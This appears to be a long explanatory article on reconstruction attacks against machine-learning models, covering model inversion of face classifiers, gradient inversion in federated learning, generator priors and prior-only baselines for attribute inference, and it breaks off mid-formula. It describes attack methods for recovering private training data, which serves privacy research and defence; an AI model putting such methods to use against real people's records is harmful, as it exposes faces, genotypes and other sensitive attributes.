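# Reconstructing private training data with learned priors: how much comes from the model and how much from the attacker

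## What reconstruction attacks recover and what a prior adds

A reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover the private examples used to train a machine-learning model. These can be photographs of faces, survey answers or hospital patients' records. The attacker may use the model's outputs, its parameters, or the messages that computers exchange while training it. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) traces the subject back to 2014 and covers more than 130 papers on attacks and defences. In the attacks with the most lifelike results, the attacker usually also has an image generator trained on public photographs that resemble the private ones. The attacker's prior is what they know or assume about the private data before using the model. The features of a reconstructed face can therefore come from the model, the prior or both, and you cannot tell which from the picture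 alone.

### Classifiers, weights and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set of classes. In face recognition, the main test case in this literature, the input is a list of pixel values and each class is a person's name. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), attacked face classifiers whose inputs had about 10,304 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Classifiers commonly also return a confidence for each class, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the input is to belong to that class. The label is the class with the highest confidence.

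A neural network's output for a given input depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. To train the network, the developer collects examples with their correct labels (the training data) and defines a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct labels low confidence. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a handful of examples and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. Training repeats this step many times, so the final weights depend on all of the training data, while a single gradient depends directly on only the few examples used to compute it.

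Federated learning makes those gradients visible to somebody else. Several participants, for instance hospitals or phone owners, train one model together and keep their data to themselves. Each computes a gradient on its own examples and sends only that to a central server, which updates the shared weights. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, write the update as

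$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $g_i$ for the gradient from participant $i$, $n$ for the number of participants and $\alpha$ for the size of the step. No photograph leaves the hospital, and that is the privacy argument for the method. But the server holds each $g_i$ and can try to work back from it to the examples. That attempt is gradient inversion. Model inversion is the corresponding attempt on a trained model, from its outputs or its weights.

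The target model is the model under attack, and the private data are its training examples. An attacker with white-box access has the target model's weights, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

### An attribute, a typical face or a copy

"Reconstruction" covers very different results. The most modest is recovering a missing attribute of a known person. In *Privacy in pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a model that recommends a starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's demographic data, medical history and genetic markers. Their attacker knows the patient's dose and everything else about the patient except one marker. The attack runs the model with each possible value of that marker and scores the value by how well the predicted dose matches the known one, multiplied by how common the patient's attribute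 values are. It then picks the value with the highest score. This predicted the marker almost as accurately as a model trained on the original records to do so.

The same procedure worked less well when Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried it on decision trees built from lifestyle surveys. Almost 60% of the time, it wrongly concluded that a person had watched pornographic videos in the past year. They then added the number of training records that had followed each branch, which the hosting service published with its trees. This gave no false positives for people in the training data, but considerably worse precision for people outside it. A pattern that merely holds in the population would have worked equally well for both groups, so the gap suggests that the attack used information specific to the training data.

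To find a class representative, the attacker starts from a label, such as a name, and searches for an input to which the classifier assigns that label with high confidence. The 2015 paper did this for faces by adjusting pixels step by step. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then used the resulting image to try to pick the right person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three networks, they succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers came close to 95%. The image was recognisable, but it was not a copy of any actual photograph. A face classifier learns to give every picture of a person the same name, so high confidence reveals little about which picture was in the training set.

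Some researchers deliberately aim for class-level results. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) try to recover the whole distribution of images in a class. They argue that an impostor needs this because a good security system may check a sequence of images rather than just one. The harm from revealing a class representative depends on what the classes are. If each class is one person, a faithful representative exposes that person's face, but if the classes are diseases and the inputs are chest X-rays, it shows what a disease typically looks like and need not expose any patient.

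The hardest result to achieve is a copy of one training example, such as a particular photograph with the same expression and background. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), ran ten attacks and found that none reproduced a training set exactly. They also matched each reconstruction to the most similar training photograph and counted how many photographs were matched at least once. For PLGMI, a generator-based attack, on a face classifier trained on 20,000 photographs, the share was 18.5% by one measure of similarity and 13.5% by two others. Even the most similar photograph need not be close to the reconstruction. Li et al. (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, also observed that many training samples withstand even the most advanced inversion attack. Shared gradients are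 a better source of copies, in some settings exact ones, for reasons covered in the discussion of gradient attacks.

### Why the evidence alone is rarely enough

All of these attacks try to invert a computation, a kind of problem that is often ill-posed. *Random forward models and log-likelihoods in Bayesian inverse problems* (2017) describes an inverse problem as ill-posed when no input fits the observed data, or when several do and are highly sensitive to the data. Inverting a classifier is an extreme case, because the attacker wants thousands of pixel values and has only a name and a confidence score. An enormous number of images will produce that score, and nearly all of them look like nothing recognizable. Wen and colleagues show images that resemble random noise but that a separately trained classifier still assigns to the intended class with confidence above 0.9.

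Bayes' rule describes how to combine such thin evidence with prior knowledge. Write $x$ for a candidate input and $y$ for what the attacker observes. Then

$$p(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

On the right, $p(y \mid x)$ is the likelihood, or how probable the observation $y$ would be if $x$ were the true input. When the target model is a classifier and $y$ is a label, attackers use the model's confidence in $y$ as the likelihood. When $y$ is a gradient, the likelihood measures how closely the gradient computed from the candidate $x$ matches it. The prior, $p(x)$, is the probability the attacker gave to $x$ before observing $y$. The left side is the posterior, the probability of $x$ after observing $y$. The symbol $\propto$ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor that makes the probabilities add up to one.

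Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$, and many attacks in effect search for an image that makes this sum large. Balunović and colleagues show that several well-known gradient attacks, published without any mention of Bayes, approximate this search with different choices for the two terms. The posterior, as *Deep Bayesian Inversion* (2018) describes it, covers all possible solutions and their probabilities, whereas a typical attack returns only one image.

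If the observation is independent of the private data, the likelihood is the same for every candidate, so the posterior equals the prior. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Security and Utility in Federated Learning* (2022) treats this case as zero leakage. Even then, an attacker with a good face generator can produce a lifelike face, but it comes entirely from the prior.

### A record of two numbers

Suppose the secret record is $(3, 4)$ and an attacker learns from the model only that $x_1 + 2x_2 = 11$. Infinitely many records fit, including $(11, 0)$, $(5, 3)$, $(0, 5.5)$ and $(-89, 50)$, and they all lie on a straight line. The likelihood is equally high everywhere on the line and zero off it, so without a prior the attacker has no reason to prefer one point on the line to another.

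Now suppose the attacker correctly believes that in records of this type the second number is always one more than the first. Substituting $x_2 = x_1 + 1$ gives $3x_1 + 2 = 11$, so the attacker recovers the secret exactly, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$.

Another attacker believes, wrongly, that the second number is always two less than the first. Substituting $x_2 = x_1 - 2$ gives $3x_1 - 4 = 11$, hence $(5, 3)$. This attacker checks the result against the model and finds $5 + 2 \cdot 3 = 11$, so it fits exactly, as the true record does. Each attacker has one definite answer and no sign of error, and nothing in the evidence shows which of them is right. A good fit therefore does not show that a reconstruction is true, even when the target model recognises a reconstructed face with 99% confidence.

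The second attacker is worse off than one with no prior knowledge. The false rule gives $(3, 4)$ a prior probability of zero, so no further evidence can make the attacker consider the true record possible again. But if the attacker also learned from the model that $x_1 + x_2 = 7$, no record would satisfy both equations and the false rule, and the attacker would know that something was wrong. The two equations alone have $(3, 4)$ as their only solution, so an attacker who has both needs no prior. A prior matters only to the extent that the evidence leaves the record undetermined.

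Counting the records that remain possible also shows how much the model and the attacker each contribute. If both numbers are whole and from 1 to 9, there are 81 possible records. The model's equation alone narrows these to five, the correct rule alone narrows them to eight, and the two together leave one. An attacker with the rule but no model would guess correctly one time in eight, and this prior-only baseline is the one to compare the attack's success against.

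### Generators as priors

An attacker can write down the prior for two numbers as a rule, but nobody can write down the rule that separates photographs of faces from other arrangements of pixels, so attackers train a generator network on public data to learn it. According to Fang and colleagues, earlier attacks without a generator performed well only on shallow networks and greyscale images and failed on deep networks and colour photographs. That changed with *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019), which describes the inversion of deep networks as ill-posed and uses a generator trained on public faces to make it tractable.

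Their generator is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns a score for how real it looks. In training, the discriminator receives real photographs as well as the generator's products and adjusts its weights to score the photographs higher, while the generator adjusts its own to raise the score of what it produces. In the variant that Zhang and colleagues use, both networks pull on one quantity,

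$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

that is, the average score of real images minus the average score of generated ones. When training goes well, the generator ends up producing convincing photographs of people who do not exist.

The short list of random numbers, $z$, is the latent code. Every code yields one image, and codes close to each other usually yield similar images, so a small change may turn the head or lengthen the hair. The attacker searches for the code whose image the target model assigns to the intended class, instead of adjusting pixels directly. This search space is much smaller, because a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while a latent code often has a few hundred or fewer. The result will look more or less like a face, because the generator produces little else. For the same reason, the attack cannot return an image that the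 generator cannot produce. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the private images lie close to the set of images the generator can produce.

The attack also has a parameter $\gamma$ that sets the weight of the prior relative to the classifier. At $\gamma = 1$, the attack follows Bayes' rule as written above. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the classifier stops affecting the result, and the attack returns random faces from the public distribution. At $\gamma = 0$, the attack ignores how probable each code is and returns the image that the classifier rates highest. The prior still limits the result in this case, because the attack searches only images that the generator can make.

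A diffusion model generates images in a different way. Its developers add random noise to real images in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and train a network to reverse the process, usually by predicting the noise in a given noisy image. To generate a new image, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove a little at a time. The starting noise serves as the latent code, although in the basic design it is as large as the image itself. Diffusion models suit Bayesian attacks because the network's correction at each step approximates the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable, which is what a search needs from the term $\log p(x)$. A developer can also train the network to take a label as input. Fang and colleagues describe an attack, DiffusionMI, that obtains those labels by running public images through the target model, then generates images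 for a chosen label and selects among the results.

### Priors from weak to strong

Statisticians distinguish diffuse priors, which spread probability widely, from informative ones, which concentrate it. *A tutorial on the Bayesian statistical approach to inverse problems* (2023) notes that an informative prior influences the posterior more. The priors in reconstruction attacks can be ranked roughly from diffuse to informative by how much they narrow the search. A highly informative prior can still narrow the search to the wrong place, as the rule $x_2 = x_1 - 2$ did.

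The weakest prior is the range of valid values. For example, a pixel lies between 0 and 1, and an age is not negative. An attacker who knows only this treats all valid inputs as equally likely, so $\log p(x)$ is constant and only the fit affects which input the attack chooses. Balunović and colleagues show that Deep Leakage from Gradients, an early gradient attack, corresponds to this uniform prior.

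A smoothness prior adds somewhat more information. Neighbouring pixels in natural images mostly have similar values, so attackers penalise total variation, the summed differences between neighbours. This rules out images that look like static, but it contains no information about faces, and a uniform grey square has the lowest possible penalty. Inverting Gradients, a later attack, relies on the total variation penalty. Its successor GradInversion adds further terms, one of which compares the candidate with statistics that the network's normalisation layers stored during training. This term counts as part of the prior in the Bayesian formula, but its information comes from the target model, not the attacker's own knowledge. The formula's two terms therefore do not always correspond to the two sources of information, the model and the attacker.

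A generator trained on related data, such as photographs of other people from another collection, is a much stronger prior than smoothness because it supplies what faces have in common. A generator trained on data from the same distribution as the private data also supplies the same cropping, lighting, and mix of ages and hairstyles. Wen and colleagues grade attackers by whether they have no data, data from a similar distribution, or data from the same distribution. Their definition gives images of a specific person as an example of "same" and the knowledge that the data are human faces as an example of "similar". Their experiments instead separate the two by collection, using FFHQ, a second set of face photographs, as the similar substitute for CelebA, the target model's dataset. It matters which meaning a paper uses, because a photograph of the victim is a far stronger prior than a photograph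 of a stranger from the same collection.

The strongest prior on the scale is a list of candidates that includes the target. The attacker then only has to choose from the list. If the candidates are $(2, 6)$, $(3, 4)$ and $(8, 8)$, the equation $x_1 + 2x_2 = 11$ identifies $(3, 4)$ as the right record, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the numbers in a record are related. Wen and colleagues consider it too strong to assume that an attacker has such a list for real training sets, and they know of no one who has tried to reconstruct data this way. An attacker who picks the right photograph out of 1,024 has an exact copy of its 12,288 pixel values, but already had that copy before the attack. The model contributed at most ten bits, enough to identify one photograph among the 1,024.

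## What an attacker could guess without the model

An attacker who must pick one photograph out of 1,024 has a 1-in-1,024 chance of being right before consulting the model. That chance is the prior-only baseline, and only the gain over it should count as leakage. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024), in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, trace this idea to work on publishing statistics by Dalenius in 1977 and by Duncan and Lambert in 1986. On their definition, published statistics disclose something if they let people determine a record more accurately than they could without them.

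The baseline attacker must know everything the real attacker knows except what comes from the target model, and must use that knowledge well. If an attack uses the victim's age, race and 5,000 records of similar people, it should be compared with the best guess from the same information, not with a random guess. If an attack reconstructs a face, the baseline is the image that the generator produces without using the target model.

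### Genotypes from a warfarin dose

The 2014 warfarin study by Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion and reported a baseline. The target model was a linear regression, which predicts a patient's stable dose as a weighted sum of the patient's attributes. The researchers trained it on 2,644 patients and held back 853 others for comparison. They tested two attackers. One knows the dose and every attribute except the genotype, and the other knows only the dose and basic demographics such as age, race, height and weight. Both also use the size of the model's typical error and the marginal frequencies (how common each value of each attribute is on its own), which medical papers commonly publish.

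Two genes affect the dose. A patient has one of three genotypes for the first, VKORC1, and one of six for the second, CYP2C9. The attack's score for a genotype $t$ is a sum over all complete records that contain $t$ and agree with the known facts:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x \,:\, x_t = t} \pi\big(y, f(x)\big)\prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i(x_i)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the dose that the model predicts for the record $x$, and $y$ is the patient's actual dose. The factor $\pi(y, f(x))$ is the probability of the actual dose given that prediction, which the attacker calculates from a bell curve whose width is the model's published error. The product multiplies the marginal frequencies $p_i$ of the record's $d$ attribute values, treating the attributes as independent because the attacker has no information about how they are related.

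Without the model, an attacker who always guesses the most common genotype is right 36% of the time for VKORC1 and 75% of the time for CYP2C9. For VKORC1, the attack raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, to about 58%. A regression that Fredrikson and colleagues trained on the private records specifically to predict the genotype was about five points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the regression beat the 75% baseline. Reported alone, an accuracy of 75% would look more alarming than one of 58%, although the model contributed nothing to it. On a second measure, which gives no credit for always guessing the most common value, the attack did slightly better than guessing for CYP2C9 as well.

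The 36% baseline is lenient because its attacker ignores the patient's race and dose. If genotype frequencies differ between ancestral groups, an attacker with a table of those frequencies could use the patient's race to beat 36% without the model. The 22 points are therefore the gain for an attacker who knows only the marginal frequencies, and a better-informed attacker would gain less from the model.

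### An inference that works on everyone

In a 2016 blog post, Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected that inferring a trait from a population-level correlation is not a privacy breach. (Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probabilities of a computation's results only within a set bound.) OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning.

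A dosing model is useful because it captures how genotype and dose are related in patients generally. Anyone who knows that relation and a person's dose can estimate the person's genotype, whether or not that person was in the training data. Deleting one patient's record would barely change the relation or the estimate based on it. On this argument, a breach of a participant's privacy has to result from their participation, so the estimate is not a breach.

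*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies done before he was born imply that he has a raised risk of cancer, but they cannot have violated his privacy. If they had, all of science would be a privacy attack. The paper was a reply to another on the US census, which had found that voters' ethnicity could be predicted from name and address about as accurately with differentially private census data as with the older data, and had concluded that the protection was inadequate. Bun and colleagues read the same result as a success, because differential privacy is supposed to preserve statistical patterns while hiding individual records.

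The argument includes the factual claim that being in the training data makes almost no difference to what an attacker can infer about you. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) accepts this claim and notes that model inversion works in exactly the same way on a record whether or not the developer trained on it. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) allows an exception for extreme overfitting, where the training sample makes up the whole class. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), a paper on data protection law, claims instead that values recovered for people in the training data will be more accurate than those inferred for anyone else.

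In the warfarin data, the attack was 3 percentage points more accurate for VKORC1 on training patients than on patients held back from training, and 1.5 points more accurate for CYP2C9. Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 different splits of the data, and on average the attack was again more accurate on the training patients. Participation therefore mattered only slightly, since roughly 19 of the 22 points gained on VKORC1 would also have been gained against a patient who had never been in the study. The gap was larger for the decision trees built from lifestyle surveys.

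### Attribute advantage

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the gap between participants and everyone else into a definition. They draw a record $z$ either from the training set $S$ or from the population distribution $\mathcal{D}$, show the attacker everything in it except the sensitive attribute, and give the attacker the model. The attribute advantage is the difference in how often the attacker then guesses correctly:

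$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid z \sim S] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid z \sim \mathcal{D}]$$

Yeom and colleagues also defined an alternative that subtracts the success of the best possible guesser without the model, which is the prior-only baseline. They preferred the first version because the alternative does not separate overfitting from learning a general trend, and they attribute inferences from a general trend to patterns that already exist in the population. Their choice has the odd side effect that an attacker can raise the score by deliberately guessing badly about outsiders. They accept this because an attacker can only do it by distinguishing members of the training set from outsiders, which is itself a leak.

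The two measures fit together. Write $a_{\text{in}}$ for the attack's accuracy on people in the training data, $a_{\text{out}}$ for its accuracy on people outside, and $a_0$ for the prior-only baseline. Then

$$a_{\text{in}} - a_0 = (a_{\text{in}} - a_{\text{out}}) + (a_{\text{out}} - a_0)$$

The left side is the gain over the baseline. The first bracket is the attribute advantage, and the second is the gain from what the attacker learns about the population through the model. For VKORC1, the equation is roughly 22 = 3 + 19. Readers can calculate both parts if a study reports all three accuracies.

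The second bracket depends on how much the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows the population distribution exactly and $a_0$ is the best guess from it, the bracket cannot be positive, because a model trained on other people's records cannot improve that guess about an outsider. Yeom and colleagues' definition assumes an attacker with this knowledge, but few real attackers have it.

A simple case shows how much the attribute advantage can leave out. Suppose that a trait has two equally common values and that switching between them changes the model's prediction by $\tau$. The model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on training records and $\sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ on others. For an attacker who picks whichever value gives the smaller error, the result that Yeom and colleagues derive amounts to

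$$\text{Adv} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_S}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_{\mathcal{D}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(k)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies below the point $k$ standard deviations above its mean. The first term is the attacker's accuracy on participants, and the second is the accuracy on outsiders. Without overfitting the two standard deviations are equal and the advantage is zero. Now let $\sigma_S = 1$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal{D}} = 2$. With $\tau = 2$, the attacker is right about 84% of participants and 69% of outsiders, an advantage of 15 points. With $\tau = 10$, the attacker is right about practically every participant and more than 99% of outsiders, so the advantage falls below one point. Someone who would otherwise have tossed a coin now knows almost everybody's trait, and the measure is close to zero.

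In classifiers, researchers have had trouble finding even the extra leakage about people whose records were in the training set. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks that fill in each possible value of the missing attribute and apply a membership test, which estimates whether a given record was in the training set. The attribute advantage was negligible, even on heavily overfitted models whose training members the same tests could identify. The filled-in records are nearly identical, and a membership test can tell a training record from a typical non-member's record, but not from a near-identical copy. The attacks did much better when they only had to find a value near the true one, and they improved further as the model overfitted more.

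### Comparing attacks with imputation

Survey statisticians have used imputation since the 1970s to fill gaps in incomplete records. They estimate the most probable value from the rest of the record. An attacker who wants to know a stranger's ethnicity can do the same with any collection of similar records, without the target model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) used imputation as the baseline for attribute inference attacks, training a neural network on the attacker's own records to predict the missing value.

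They built two large data sets for the purpose. Texas-100X holds 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 holds 1,676,013 records from 2019 US census survey data, and the target model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. Each target model was a small neural network trained on 50,000 records. The Texas model clearly overfitted, with 61% accuracy on its training data and 46% on new records, while the census model hardly did (88% and 86%).

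In a first comparison, the attacker guessed gender and race or ethnicity for every record. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the black-box attacks in three of the four tests, including attacks by Yeom and colleagues and, more recently, Mehnaz and colleagues. The only black-box attack that did about as well as imputation multiplied the model's confidence by the imputed probability, so most of its performance came from imputation.

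Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attack infers rare values, which are often the ones people most want to hide. Jayaraman and Evans therefore also had the attacker choose, from 10,000 training records, the 100 most likely to belong to Hispanic patients (about 28% of Texas-100X) or Asian respondents (about 6% of Census19). Their black-box attack fills in the sensitive value and ranks the records by the model's confidence in the correct label.

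They also designed a white-box attack, which reads the activations of the network's neurons, the intermediate units between input and output. The attacker takes records whose ethnicity is known and sets the ethnicity in every record to Hispanic. Some neurons respond more strongly to the patients who really were Hispanic than to those whose entry the attacker changed. The attack ranks new candidates by a weighted average of the activations of the ten neurons with the clearest difference.

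The table shows the number of correct picks out of 100, averaged over five runs. Picking at random would get about 28 right for Texas-100X and 6 for Census19.

| Source of the attacker's records | Number of records | Imputation | Black-box plus imputation | White-box alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X, same distribution | 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 49 |
| | 500 | 39 | 42 | 52 |
| | 50 | 24 | 33 | 47 |
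| Texas-100X, small hospitals | 5,000 | 44 | 48 | 49 |
| | 500 | 41 | 39 | 49 |
| | 50 | 37 | 38 | 52 |
| Census19, same distribution | 5,000 | 91 | 89 | 85 |
| | 500 | 25 | 27 | 82 |
| | 50 | 55 | 60 | 67 |
| Census19, least populous areas | 5,000 | 90 | 84 | 86 |
| | 500 | 46 | 56 | 85 |
| | 50 | 42 | 63 | 65 |

The black-box attack alone did no better than random picks on either data set. Combining it with imputation made little difference in most settings, but with 50 records from the least populous census areas it raised the count from 42 to 63, well beyond the variation between runs. With 5,000 records from the right distribution, imputation also beat the white-box attack. Combining those two gave at best 64 on Texas-100X, which is within the noise, so an attacker with good data had almost nothing to gain from the model on this measure.

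When the attacker had less data, imputation got worse, but the white-box attack mostly held up. On Texas-100X, an attacker with 500 records got 39 right by imputation and 52 from the neurons. Combining the two methods by multiplying their scores got 62 right, as many as imputation alone got with 5,000 records, so access to the network's weights made up for having about 4,500 fewer patient records.

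Using data from another distribution hurt imputation only when the difference was relevant to the guess. In the 266 smallest Texas hospitals, 19% of patients were Hispanic, compared with 28% overall, and imputation from 5,000 of their records scored 44. In the seven largest hospitals, 30% of patients were Hispanic, and imputation from 5,000 of their records scored 63, as good as with records from the right distribution. On Census19, 5,000 records from sparsely or densely populated areas worked nearly as well as records from the right distribution.

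Some of the largest gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. On Census19, imputation got 55 right with 50 records but only 25 with 500, and more data should not make a competent method worse. A method better suited to small samples might have reduced the white-box attack's 57-point lead in that row. The Texas figures are safer evidence because they show the same pattern of gains with a more stable baseline.

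The Texas model exposed some individuals even to an attacker who had 5,000 records. Jayaraman and Evans looked at patients whom imputation rated as unlikely to be Hispanic but whose neuron values strongly indicated that they were. There were about 76 such patients per run, and about 39 of them (51%) were Hispanic, compared with 28% in the data as a whole. An attacker who acted on this signal would still be wrong about roughly half of these patients.

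### People outside the data

The white-box gains came mostly from what the network had learned about the population. Jayaraman and Evans removed the roughly 39 exposed patients from the training data and retrained the Texas model. About 23 of those patients were still exposed, and about 11 others had become exposed.

They also trained models with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter bound. On Texas-100X, the white-box attack then got 49 out of 100 right among training records and 48 among others. Differential privacy is meant to produce that near-equality, so the retraining experiment is better evidence about ordinary models. The guarantee did not stop the inference. Although the attribute advantage was 0.01, an attacker with 50 records still made 22 more correct picks than imputation did.

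In the warfarin study, differential privacy at the same setting did reduce the attacker's advantage over the baseline, to about five points for VKORC1. But in clinical trials simulated by Fredrikson and colleagues, private models with $\varepsilon$ of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times that of current practice. The noise had probably blurred the relation between genotype and dose, which both the attacker and the doctors needed.

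Jayaraman and Evans argue that population inference adds risk unless the population's statistics are already public, as the link between smoking and cancer is. A hospital's or an insurer's statistics may not be public, and a model trained on its data can reveal these statistics to a stranger. Someone who loses a job over an inferred diagnosis is harmed equally whether or not their own record helped to train the model.

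Bun and colleagues could answer that the link between smoking and cancer was once unknown too, and that publishing it exposed every smoker to the same kind of inference. The first study to report the link would count as a leak when measured against the prior-only baseline. The experiments cannot settle whether it should, because the disagreement is over whether privacy protects a person's decision to contribute data or protects the person against whatever others can find out. People can avoid a leak that depends on their own record by withholding it, but this does not prevent an inference from the population. The remaining options in that case are to restrict access to the model or limit what it discloses.

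## Reconstructing faces from a classifier with a generative prior

An attacker who wants one missing attribute can try every possible value, but a photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, so the attacker has to search for it. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues searched without a generator, which worked on shallow networks. *The Secret Revealer*, which Zhang and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in 2020, added a generator and made the search work on deep networks. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well an attacker does with the model alone and with the generator alone, so their results are direct evidence about where a reconstructed face comes from.

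### Searching over pixels

The attack by Fredrikson and colleagues starts from a black image $x$ and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels to reduce

$$c(x) = 1 - p_k(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that the image shows person $k$. It takes at most 5,000 steps and stops early once the confidence no longer improves. Nothing in $c(x)$ rewards an image for looking like a face.

The target models learned to recognise 40 people from seven greyscale photographs each. The simplest had no hidden layers and misclassified 7.5% of new photographs. A network with one hidden layer misclassified 4.2%, and one with two hidden layers misclassified 3.3%. The more accurate networks gave worse reconstructions. The simplest network yielded sharp features in 1.4 seconds, the one with one hidden layer yielded a faint outline after more than 20 minutes, and the one with two yielded a blur. When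 workers compared reconstructions from the simplest network with line-ups that did not always include the victim, they answered correctly 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing.

A little algebra explains why the simplest network was so easy to invert. For each person $k$ it computes a score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and converts the 40 scores into confidences that add up to one. A training step of size $\alpha$ on a photograph $x$ changes the weights by

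$$\Delta w_k = \alpha\,(t_k - p_k)\,x$$

where $t_k$ is 1 if the photograph shows person $k$ and 0 otherwise. The step adds a faint copy of the photograph to the weights of the person shown and subtracts fainter copies from everyone else's. Apart from their starting values, the final weights for person $k$ are therefore a weighted sum of the training photographs. The attack moves the pixels in the direction $w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j$, the weights for person $k$ minus an average of everyone's, so it builds its image out of the training photographs themselves. The result blends several pictures of the victim, which is why people recognise it although it copies none of them. The attacker needs no prior here, because the facial features all come from the model.

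For the network with two hidden layers, Fredrikson and colleagues added a weak prior. They searched the compressed representation in the first hidden layer instead of the pixels, and after each step they decoded the candidate, removed noise, sharpened it and encoded it again. This made the reconstructions noticeably cleaner, though they were still worse than those from the simplest network.

The attack also works with black-box access if the attacker estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. This was practical for the simplest network, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that attacking each of the others would take 50 to 80 days. They found that rounding the reported confidences to the nearest 0.05 made the black-box reconstructions unrecognisable, but did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

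### Why pixel search fails on deep networks

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of search against three deep face recognition networks. In every case it found images that the target model assigned to the intended person, but they showed meaningless patterns, and a separate classifier almost never recognised the person in them. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

Training adjusts a network's output on photographs, but nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look nothing like a photograph. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) gives this as the reason model inversion is "notoriously ineffective" against convolutional networks, the standard design for images. Deep networks assign confident labels across large regions of the input space that contain no real examples. Earlier researchers had slightly changed pictures of a school bus, a temple and a dog so that a network labelled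 all of them as ostriches, and others had found random-looking images that a network labelled as aeroplanes. An attacker whose search ends in a region without real examples may believe they have recovered something sensitive when the image is meaningless.

In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how badly the search goes astray. They treat realistic faces as a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. From any face on this surface, a few directions lead to other faces, for example by turning the head or widening the mouth. All other directions lead off the surface. If $g$ is the gradient that the attacker follows and $P$ keeps only the part of it that runs along the surface, the alignment score is

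$$\frac{\lVert P g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

which is 1 for a gradient that points entirely along the surface and 0 for one that points straight off it. A random direction scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the number of directions along the surface and $d$ the number of pixel values. One of their generators has 100 numbers in its latent code and produces colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, so chance is $\sqrt{100/12{,}288}$, or about 0.09. The gradients of ordinary face classifiers scored only slightly higher. Squaring the score gives the share of the gradient's squared length that runs along the surface, and at 0.09 this is less than 1%.

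The score also stayed low throughout the attack while the classifier's confidence climbed steadily. The measurement uses a generator's output in place of the set of real faces, so it can't count a direction as useful if the generator doesn't cover it. Even so, it explains why a pixel search produces static. The search can reach the required confidence by moving in directions unrelated to faces.

### Training a generator and searching its latent codes

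The attack in *The Secret Revealer* has two stages and requires white-box access. In the first, the attacker trains a GAN on public faces. The photographs need no labels and need not include any of the victims. The training objective is the difference in average scores between real and generated images, as given earlier, plus a diversity term that the generator $G$ tries to make large:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2)) \rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert}\right]$$

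Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two random latent codes, and $F$ is the part of the target model that extracts features from an image before the final classification. The term is large when different codes produce faces that the target model represents differently. Without it, the generator might vary only details that make no difference to the target model, such as the background, and the attacker could not tell which code best fits a name. Because the term uses the target model during training, the generator does not draw only on the attacker's own knowledge.

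In the second stage, the attacker holds the generator fixed and looks for the latent code

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \underbrace{-D(G(z))}_{\text{prior loss}} \; + \; 100 \cdot \underbrace{\big(-\log C(G(z))\big)}_{\text{identity loss}}$$

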